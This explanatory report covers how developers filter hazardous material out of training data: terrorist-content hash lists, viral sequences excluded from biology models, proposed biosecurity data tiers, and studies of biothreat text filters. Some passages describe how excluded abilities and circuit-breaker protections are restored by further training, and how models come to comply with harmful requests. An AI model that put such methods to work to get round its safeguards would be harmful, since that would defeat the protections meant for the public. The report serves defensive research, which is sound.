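The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an organisation of technology companies, runs a database of hashes that its members use to find terrorist material on their platforms. The database works much like the lists of abuse images. GIFCT supports cryptographic hashes and perceptual hashes such as PDQ.

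Until 2021 the database contained only images and videos, mostly from Islamist groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In July 2021, Reuters reported that GIFCT would add text, partly to cover white supremacists and far-right militias (Culliford, 2021). ASIS's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists* lists three additions: manifestos by attackers, publications with a terrorist organisation's branding, and web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, has found terrorist content.

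GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting rules. An item qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- It is associated with an entity on the UN list.
- A perpetrator or accomplice made it, and the attack led GIFCT to activate its emergency procedure.
- It belongs to one of the three categories added in 2021.

The manifestos and publications are usually PDF files, and perceptual hashes for images are poorly suited to pages of text. GIFCT instead extracts the words and hashes them with TLSH, which gives similar texts similar hashes. This should help with training data too, because web datasets usually keep a document's words and discard its layout.

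GIFCT's database contains very few texts. In March 2023 it covered about 280,000 distinct images, 90,000 videos and 200 PDF texts, according to GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). A short list of texts may still be useful, because few attackers write manifestos and followers share the same ones for years. But it covers only a small fraction of extremist writing, and GIFCT itself calls hashing an imperfect solution.

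People also agree less about what belongs on this list than about what counts as an abuse image. The UN list gave GIFCT an outside authority but left out most far-right groups, so GIFCT had to decide for itself which of them to add. A text hash also cannot distinguish an admirer's copy of a manifesto from a court judgment or historian's article that reprints much of it.

#### Blocking web addresses

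The addresses from Tech Against Terrorism are a different kind of entry because they identify a location instead of its contents. Builders of text datasets also filter by address, on a larger scale. Those who built RefinedWeb, the web dataset behind the Falcon language models, dropped pages whose sites were on a blocklist of mostly adult and fraudulent sites before extracting any text.

Checking a web address against a list takes very little computation, and it works however the text is worded. But blocking a whole site also removes its harmless pages, and it misses documents reposted on unlisted sites. Sites move, so the list needs frequent updates.

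### Which texts behave like fixed files

A text can be matched like a fixed file when people have a reason to pass it on unchanged. Followers of a terrorist group want its original magazine, and people who discuss a well-known test question usually paste it. Criminals reuse working malware, although they also alter it to escape detection. Word runs, text hashes or signatures can be used to identify such material, roughly as perceptual hashes are used for photographs, and a list of a few hundred items can be useful.

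Matching fails when readers want the information and don't care about the wording. A method, explanation or solution is just as useful after someone translates or rewords it, and several people may have written it down independently, leaving no single original to list. Spiesberger's results suggest that models benefit from rewordings too, though the team tested puzzles and programming problems, not dangerous knowledge.

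A document can be both a known item and a source of dangerous instructions. If an issue of a terrorist magazine includes instructions for an attack, a developer can use a text hash to remove every copy of that issue from a training set, but the hash won't match a forum post that explains the same instructions in different words. To find the post, the developer needs a method that detects its subject, such as a keyword list or a classifier.

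## Pathogen sequences left out of biological models

A virus's genetic sequence resembles a fixed file much more than a set of instructions does. It is a string of letters, and public databases record which organism it came from. Governments also publish lists of the pathogens they consider most dangerous. Developers of AI models for biology can use the pathogen names to decide which sequences to leave out of training, so they have something like a reference list, which technical hazards usually lack.

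Developers exclude pathogen sequences because a model might learn from them to do harmful things, such as help someone design a more dangerous virus. Unlike possessing abuse images, possessing the sequences is not itself the harm, and scientists legally share pathogen genomes to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests.

### What the models learn from

The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025. The model learns from DNA by reading a sequence one letter at a time (A, C, G or T) and predicting the next. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the larger version on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Nobody marked where the genes were, but the model still learned that mutations are unlikely in the three letters that start a gene.

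Researchers measure how well such a model predicts a sequence by its perplexity. For a sequence of L letters, where p is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × the sum of log p over all L letters)

A model that guesses evenly among the four letters has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect one has a perplexity of 1.

Researchers can use the same probabilities to rank mutations. Natural selection removes most harmful mutations, so a damaging change tends to produce a sequence unlike anything in the training data, and the model gives it a low probability. To test the ranking, researchers compare it with laboratory measurements of how well each mutant works and report a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

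ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learns from proteins, which are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes training the model to fill in randomly hidden parts of each protein's sequence, structure and description. The largest version learned from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Users can ask ESM3 for a new protein with a particular shape or function.

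According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), biological tools will probably continue to depend on large datasets. Choosing that data is therefore one of the few ways to control what the tools can do.

### Excluding sequences by name

Brixi and colleagues excluded from their training data the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Most of the excluded viruses pose no danger to people. Excluding only the dangerous ones would work less well, because related viruses have similar genomes and a model could learn much of the same information from a dangerous virus's harmless relatives.

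Government lists are narrower. The US Select Agents and Toxins List, which names the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may handle only under federal rules, has 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. EvolutionaryScale used this list for the small version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The company removed data related to viruses, as well as some proteins from listed organisms, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

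Government lists identify pathogens by name, and the labels in public databases connect those names to the sequences in a training set. Looking up a label is fast and needs no threshold. It also avoids most arguments about what belongs on the list, because taxonomists have already classified the organisms.

A developer who excludes pathogens by label doesn't check the sequences themselves. This is like removing images by their captions, though biologists label sequences far more carefully than websites caption pictures. Labels are least useful for DNA from soil, seawater or animal guts, which contains mixed fragments from many organisms, including some species nobody has described. Evo 2's training data includes 854 billion letters from such samples.

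### Excluding sequences by similarity

Developers can also compare the sequences themselves. Similarity search lines up two sequences so that as many letters as possible agree, then counts the matches. Changing the seventh letter of the invented sequence ACGTTGCAAC leaves nine of the ten letters the same, so the two versions are 90 percent identical. Adding a T at the front instead shifts every letter by one place, and a position-by-position comparison would find only two matches. A search program allows for the shift and finds all ten.

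Like perceptual hashing, similarity search tolerates small changes, needs a threshold and depends on the list. Photographs with nearly the same hash are usually copies of one picture, whereas similar proteins usually descend from a common ancestor and often have similar functions. Similarity search can therefore use one listed protein to find unlisted relatives, much as Thiel used embeddings to search outwards from confirmed images. But some viral proteins have harmless relatives in ordinary cells, so a loose threshold removes those too.

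Sequence similarity is also an imperfect guide to what a protein does. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein working, while two very different sequences can do the same job. Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to design a protein that glows green and whose sequence is only 58 percent identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. They estimate that natural evolution would take more than 500 million years to produce a difference that large.

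### What exclusion did to Evo 2

The exclusion seems to have worked as Brixi and colleagues intended. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and its rankings of mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. When the team tried to generate human virus proteins with the model, the results were effectively random. On bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 ranked mutations about as well as the best comparable protein models.

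Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the smaller version of Evo 2 more thoroughly. They measured three abilities:

| Ability | Task | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling sequences | Predict the genomes of viruses that infect people | 10,247,388 sequences from 1,795 species |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | Rank mutations in viral proteins | 156,178 mutations from 16 sets of experiments |
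| Predicting virulence | Estimate how deadly influenza A strains are to mice | 369 measurements |

On the mutation task, Evo 2's average correlation was only 0.034, much lower than that of protein models trained without exclusions.

The team also found traces of viral information inside the unmodified model, which suggests that it had learned a little about viruses from the organisms left in the training data. But when the team examined a text model with no DNA training in the same way for the effects of mutations, it scored about two-thirds as high as Evo 2. Much of the signal therefore came from something other than what Evo 2 had learned about biology.

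Even the higher scores that Wei, Siegel and Henderson obtained in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* are too low to be of much practical use. They put the correlation for mutations at around 0.2 and call that far too low for reliable misuse. They tested a single model and measured virulence for a single kind of virus.

Neither study can show how well Evo 2 would have done at these tasks if its developers had excluded nothing, because nobody has trained such a version. Viruses might be hard to predict even without the exclusions.

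### Comparing models with and without viral data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models. They used the design of ESM-2, an older relative of ESM3, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). At each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and others on data with some proteins removed.

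The narrowest exclusion removed proteins labelled as coming from viruses that infect people. Broader exclusions extended this to all viruses that infect eukaryotes, or to all viruses. The broadest also used similarity search to remove close relatives of viral proteins, whatever their label.

The team tested how well each model could fill in hidden amino acids, rank mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch. This table shows how much the average correlation for mutations improved between the smallest and largest models:

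| Proteins tested | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

As model size increased, models trained without viral data improved on viral proteins only about a third as much as models trained with it, while performing almost as well on other proteins. Excluding the data therefore made more difference in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. Below 650 million parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

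Removing viral proteins had much smaller side effects than removing pictures of children, which made Creţu and colleagues' models worse at drawing playgrounds. One reason is that labels and similarity search separate viral proteins from others far more accurately than their filter recognised children. Another is that training on viral proteins barely helps a model with non-viral ones, so removing them does little harm to its performance on the rest.

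A narrow exclusion had much of the effect of a broad one. In models with 650 million parameters, removing the 0.11 percent of entries that came from viruses that infect people raised perplexity on viral proteins by about 11 percent. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives, 4.8 percent of the entries, raised it by about 17 percent. Even the broadest exclusion changed perplexity on non-viral proteins by less than 1 percent.

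The effects behind these averages varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the damage to the largest model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids, and were the only family for which the team could be confident that the ranking of mutations got worse. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so they had more ability to lose there. Exclusion changed very little for families that the unfiltered models already predicted badly.

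Excluding only some viral families also left the 650-million-parameter models generally performing about as well as before on the others. A developer therefore has to list every family that matters, and the method would offer little protection against a newly discovered virus in a family that nobody excluded.

Maiwald and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each combination of size and data. They tested only one model design, which is relatively weak on viruses to begin with, and trained for fewer steps than the original ESM-2 developers. The gap was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have produced a larger effect. They did not test whether a model could help someone cause harm.

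Wei's and Maiwald's teams both found that people with an open model and suitable data could restore much of the excluded ability at fairly low cost. Brixi and colleagues had warned of this when they released Evo 2. How well excluding data works for a model that anyone can download therefore depends largely on who can get the missing data.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, a group of biologists, AI researchers and lawyers proposed controlling the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, gives a short version of the proposal, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer one. The system has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates that of laboratory safety levels, but the two sets of levels do not correspond.

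The criterion is how much a type of data is expected to help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of who uses it |
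| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance |

At the two strictest levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside secure computing systems, and only checked results could leave. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that health researchers already work with patient records under similar rules.

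The rules would cover only data that scientists have yet to create. This is a large gap, because most of the data relevant to protein models is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues point out. The proposal depends on future data being more dangerous than existing data. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* provides some support for this, identifying a shortage of functional data as a current barrier to better models. Functional data comes from experiments that show what a sequence does, whereas public databases consist mostly of sequences alone.

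#### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the classification rules. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, and a local or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would apply to both private companies and government-funded laboratories.

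Each developer currently decides alone what to exclude. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the people behind the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to make their "best guess."

After a conference in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. Scientists broadly agree that some data may need protection, but they may not agree on the framework's five levels.

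### Objections to the data levels

Some critics argue that restrictions would slow the response to disease. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and controlling epidemics, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but someone would first have to recognise that the outbreak was significant.

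*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests this against the events of January 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results well before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, so a panel would have had to grant an exception before anyone knew how far the virus would spread.

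A rule that automatically opened data on any newly emerging virus would avoid this delay but would also release some of the data the system is meant to protect. Delays are a realistic worry, since Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data.

The levels assume that models need functional data to learn dangerous traits, but some existing models predict how well viruses function from sequences alone. If models can learn enough that way, restricting new functional data would achieve little, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports similar doubts from experts who think designers can often use unrelated or widely available data.

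Maiwald's results partly answer this. The models became good at predicting a viral family's proteins only when they were trained on data from that family. That supports restricting data by family, but it provides little evidence about functional data, since the models learned only from sequences. Two of the study's authors, Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the longer version of the proposal.

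Even a well-designed American system would have limited reach. Data moves easily between countries, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Governments and companies may also train models on data they never publish, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what these models can do.

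### Hazards that have no name

An existing classification of organisms lets a developer exclude whole groups consistently and with little effort, instead of judging the danger of each sequence separately. This works best when the hazard belongs to a group, as with viruses that infect eukaryotes, and when losing the group's harmless members is acceptable. Virologists are affected most by the loss, because a model trained without these viruses' sequences is less useful for designing vaccines.

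Governments drew up their lists to control who handles dangerous organisms, and the names on them correspond poorly to what a model can learn from sequences. A weakened laboratory strain may share its name with a deadly one, and a modified virus may be dangerous even though its natural form is not listed. New sequences designed by AI have no species label and may not resemble anything known, so CSIS expects list-based screening of synthetic DNA orders to miss them.

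The upper BDLs try to deal with this by classifying data according to what it reveals about a virus's behaviour. That is closer to the hazard, but nobody can check a database to see whether a piece of data is covered. Each definition covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US research rules for using that phrase, because it left scientists to apply a vague standard. They want the board to replace the phrase with specific virus families, types of data and quantities. That would make the rules easier to apply, but it would also turn them back into a list, which the board would have to update as biologists learn what else is dangerous.

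## Filtering biothreat text without an existing list

No clearinghouse keeps a list of text about how viruses spread or how laboratories modify them. Such text has no label like the virus name that comes with a viral genome in a public database. It appears in journal papers, lecture notes, news stories and exam questions, and people can word the same facts in many ways.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biothreat text without an existing list, then compared language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. Several AI companies had said they filtered harmful text out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they found it or how they knew the filter worked.

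### Examples instead of a list

The team started with examples of the text it wanted to remove, which came from the makers of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public test of knowledge used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Its biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote them on topics that are close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, so researchers can discuss their results openly. The test's makers also collected 24,453 research papers on the same topics, including papers they had used to write the questions. Researchers have to apply for access to these papers. A second collection has 66,360 papers on general biology.

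An entry on a reference list identifies one item and its near-copies. An example paper helps only if a program can learn from it what other relevant documents look like. O'Brien's team used the papers to build both a blocklist and a classifier. They made the blocklist from 15,231 of the papers and kept another 4,888 for tuning and testing:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, picked out the scientific terms in each paper that rarely appear in ordinary writing.
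2. Llama then considered each term on its own, and the team dropped any that it did not judge relevant to biological risk.
3. The team compared how often each term appeared in the example papers and in the general biology papers. They kept it only if the example papers made up at least 40 percent of its occurrences.

This left 6,178 terms on the blocklist. The team needed the general biology papers as much as the examples, to separate terms associated with the hazard from ordinary biology terms. Even so, a term could stay on the list when most of its uses were in harmless papers. To reduce accidental matches, the program flags a document only if it contains at least two of the terms.

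### Why the blocklist can be imprecise

On a mixed test set of papers, rewritten papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98.21 percent of the relevant documents (recall), but only 44.02 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant (precision), and the rest were harmless.

That balance makes sense when a classifier checks the flagged documents afterwards. The classifier can clear a document that the blocklist wrongly flags, but it never sees a document that the blocklist misses, so that document goes into the training data. If the blocklist catches a share r₁ of the relevant documents and the classifier catches a share r₂ of those, the recall of the whole filter is r₁r₂, which cannot exceed r₁ however good the classifier is.

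The blocklist also saves computation, because looking up words takes very little. It cleared 91.58 percent of the 410 million web documents in the main training set and left about 35 million. Even with the classifier checking all of those, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

The two test scores are a poor guide to how the blocklist performs on the web, because the team's test set included 7,664 web pages that the blocklist had already flagged and Llama had then labelled. The 1,027 relevant pages among them automatically counted as correct detections, and the other 6,637 as false positives. Without these pages, the blocklist's recall was 98.02 percent and its precision was 58.28 percent.

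Llama's labels give a better idea of precision. The team used Llama to label about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it labeled 8,538 of them, or 11.4 percent, as containing relevant knowledge. Precision was much higher on the test set mainly because more than a third of its documents were relevant. If the 75,000 pages are typical, relevant documents make up only about 1 percent of the web data.

Nobody has measured recall on web pages, because the team did not label any pages that passed the blocklist. A blog post that explains a technique in everyday words might contain none of the 6,178 terms.

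### Training the classifier

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads text but does not write it. The team trained it on 198,184 labelled documents:

| Source | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers that a language model rewrote | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages that Llama labelled | 6,485 | 53,051 |
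| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The examples' main weakness is that nearly all of them are scientific papers. A classifier trained only on papers might learn to recognise academic writing and miss the same facts elsewhere. To address this, the team used a smaller Llama model to rewrite each example paper as a lecture, an exam and an article. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so that the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had seen in training.

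The harmless documents included papers on biology, physics, economics, law and computer security. The web pages were especially useful because the blocklist had flagged all of them, and the classifier would have to label this kind of page.

Llama assigned about 30 percent of the labels, and these are the only ones the classifier had for real web pages. Under Llama's written guidelines, borderline cases counted as relevant. Where Llama misapplied the guidelines, the classifier probably learned the same mistake, and the test set would not reveal it, because Llama also labelled the web pages there.

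### How much the filters removed

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, in a stage called annealing, included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. For the models trained on filtered data, the team repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

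Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42 percent of the web documents and 9.36 percent of those in the final stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96 percent. The team had set the classifier's cut-off very low, so it removed even documents it scored as only slightly suspicious.

The weakest version of the filter used the classifier in both stages with a much higher cut-off, removing a document only if the classifier rated it more likely relevant than not. This removed 0.94 percent of the web documents and 2.02 percent in the final stage. The first figure is very close to the one implied by Llama's labels, which is 11.4 percent of 8.42 percent, or about 0.96 percent. The classifier had learned from those labels, which weakens the agreement as evidence, but it still suggests that nearly nine in ten of the web documents the blocklist removed were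 harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the weakest filter but did not include it in their main tests, so it isn't clear whether a developer could get the same protection by removing 1 percent of the data instead of 8 percent.

Even with the low cut-off, the classifier let through some harmless documents and removed others that had nothing to do with the hazard. A small sample of removed documents included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The team had asked Llama to leave everyday pandemic words off the blocklist, but non-technical writing about COVID-19 was still a common source of false positives. Translation exercises may have caused others, because the classifier had learned only from English text.

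### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing scores 25 percent. The team gave three other models only the answer options, and all three still chose the correct answer for 405 questions. Removing those left 868 questions.

For a harder test, the team gave the model only the question and calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers, adjusting for their length. This test used 1,076 questions, because the others made no sense without the options.

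| Filter on web pages | Filter in the final stage | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

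Every filtered model scored within two points of random guessing when the options were hidden. When the options were shown, even the best-filtered model still had half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some questions probably still contained clues, and a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models alike by about two points, so the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to unfamiliarity with the format. The differences between the filters are small enough to be mostly chance.

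The general tests covered school and university subjects, common sense and reading. Filtering did not noticeably lower the average score. Some filtered models scored higher, but nearly all of the largest gain came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is almost five points higher than the one used in this average, so the gain is probably noise. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, using the blocklist alone lowered the score by 1.7 points. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced that drop to 0.1 points.

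EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, reports that the team was surprised by how little effect deleting so much harmless text had. It concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That is reasonable for general ability, but many of the removed documents were biomedical and public health papers, and a virologist might notice gaps in the model's knowledge that a test of common sense does not measure.

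The unfiltered model also had fairly little knowledge of hazardous biology. The team stopped training it once it passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, and its final score was 52.79 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 72.43 percent. A filter that works for a model that would have learned little anyway may leave more of this knowledge in a stronger one.

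### Resistance to further training

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the team tried to put the missing knowledge back. They trained each model on two passes through the example papers, about 300 million tokens in total. The filtered models improved but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering, was much easier to undo. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a topic. Before any tampering, it suppressed WMDP-Bio scores about as well as filtering did. But a small amount of training on the papers brought the scores back, and even training on harmless Wikipedia articles removed most of the protection. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia did not raise their scores at all. Circuit breaking blocks access to knowledge that the model still has, whereas a filtered model never learned the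 material.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a large amount. The training took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone able to do that could train for longer. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and examples of truly dangerous knowledge would require rarer expertise. So, as with Evo 2, the protection depends on who can get the missing data.

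A later experiment found a much lower figure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, using medicine as a safe substitute for a real hazard. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the filtered model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

The difference probably comes mostly from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts, whereas O'Brien's team tested models with questions about facts. The models and filters also differed, so neither number is a general measure of how long filtering lasts.

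Glarou and Jaggi also used the deleted documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed text. Undoing this took about 2.1 million tokens, some 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone, with little loss on general text. O'Brien's team had instead trained models on rewritten papers full of false information about biological threats. This did not help, and it often raised WMDP-Bio scores, perhaps because the false papers still taught the model enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

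### Information in the prompt

Filtering removes biothreat information from what a model remembers, but the model can still use that information if it appears in the prompt. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of example papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary.

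Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences worked when the team trained the model on the papers and then also gave it the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the model works as an agent, because it can find documents, combine them and apply them to a task its user could not do alone. But a filtered model's ability to use documents it retrieves can also be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. EleutherAI suggests training a single filtered model for everyone and giving vetted researchers a version connected to a database of the material that was filtered out.

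### A filter built from the test's own sources

The example papers include those on which the WMDP-Bio questions are based, so the blocklist and classifier target the same topics on which the team later tested the models. A low score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed those topics, but weak evidence about dangerous knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

The overlap made the filter look better, but it also made the attempt to restore the knowledge a harder test of the filter. The team trained the models on the same papers experts had drawn the questions from, and few attackers would have material so closely matched to their goal.

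A fairer test of the filter would use questions on related hazards that other experts had written from other papers. The team's 1,000 additional questions come from the same collection, so they do not provide this test.

### Which other hazards would suit this method

The method works best when a hazard has its own vocabulary. Scientists use precise terms that seldom appear elsewhere, so a blocklist can rule out more than nine-tenths of the web before the classifier starts. Chemical weapons probably meet this condition. Computer hacking is harder to filter because defenders and attackers describe the same flaws in the same words. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

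For filtering to work well, the hazard also has to consist of knowledge. Filtering out toxic writing has worked less well, and has sometimes left models easier to manipulate. O'Brien's team tested a model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and it complied more often than the unfiltered model when the prompt contained examples of compliance. The team suspects that a model can pick up an insulting tone or a willingness to obey from almost any text, but can learn a specific laboratory fact only from the few documents that contain it.

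Filters can fail even for biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI reused older filters for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) material when it trained the open model gpt-oss, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others don't.

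Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of small models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and found that filtering had a greater effect on the larger ones. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, the filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

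### How many examples a new hazard would need

O'Brien's team never tried the method with fewer papers, so nobody knows whether 15,231 was far more than necessary. Research on other kinds of text suggests that a classifier can work with much less training data. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a general-purpose model on classification tasks from 24 published papers, in place of each paper's method. With written instructions and no examples, the model matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. On a smaller group of tasks where the general-purpose model had fallen short, training an open language model on 500 labelled examples closed 97 percent of the typical gap.

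None of those tasks involved finding dual-use text. The instructions most often failed when the labellers had followed a rule that was not clear from the category's name. This would be a serious problem for a category like "relevant to biological weapons", because experts have to decide where ordinary virology ends. A few hundred well-chosen borderline cases may train a classifier to make that distinction better than thousands of obvious ones.

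A developer could write down the experts' rules and have a language model label the rest, as O'Brien's team did with web pages. The labels would have to be accurate. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels used for filtering, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They also trained a large classifier on a small one's labels. The large one did better than the small one with labels for individual words, but worse with labels for whole documents, the kind O'Brien's team used. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

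Testing the filter also requires examples, separate from those used to build it. If a filter catches 98 of 100 test documents, its true recall could be from 93 to nearly 100 percent. With the 2,444 example papers in O'Brien's test set, the uncertainty at the same catch rate would be about half a percentage point either way. The test documents should also include forum posts, video transcripts and other everyday formats, because even a precise figure for research papers is a poor guide to recall on the rest of the web.

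A reasonable starting point for a new hazard might therefore be several hundred expert-labelled documents for training and about a thousand for testing, plus a large set of harmless documents from the same field. This estimate is extrapolated from other tasks. The developer would also need a test like WMDP-Bio to check whether the model trained on the filtered data still had the hazardous knowledge, and experts would have to write that test too.

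WMDP's creators could share the papers they chose with other researchers because the papers were harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. A collection of real examples would be a guide to the most dangerous documents available, and even a filter's output can be sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld their filtered training data as a precaution. A trusted organisation would need to hold any collection of real examples, as clearinghouses do with abuse images. Developers might have to send their data there for checking or receive only the finished classifier.

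## How AI developers detect weapons-related text

O'Brien's team published nearly everything about its filter, but the companies that train the largest models usually say little about theirs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually detailed account in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared a list of names with several detectors that judge from a document's content whether it is about CBRN weapons. They then trained models on the filtered data to see which filter worked.

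### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector used a list of named entities (names of particular things) that the team thought called for extra caution. A program searched each document for these names and scored it by their density, so five matches in a 500-word page count for much more than five in a long history book. The drawback is that a short dangerous passage in a long harmless document gets a low score.

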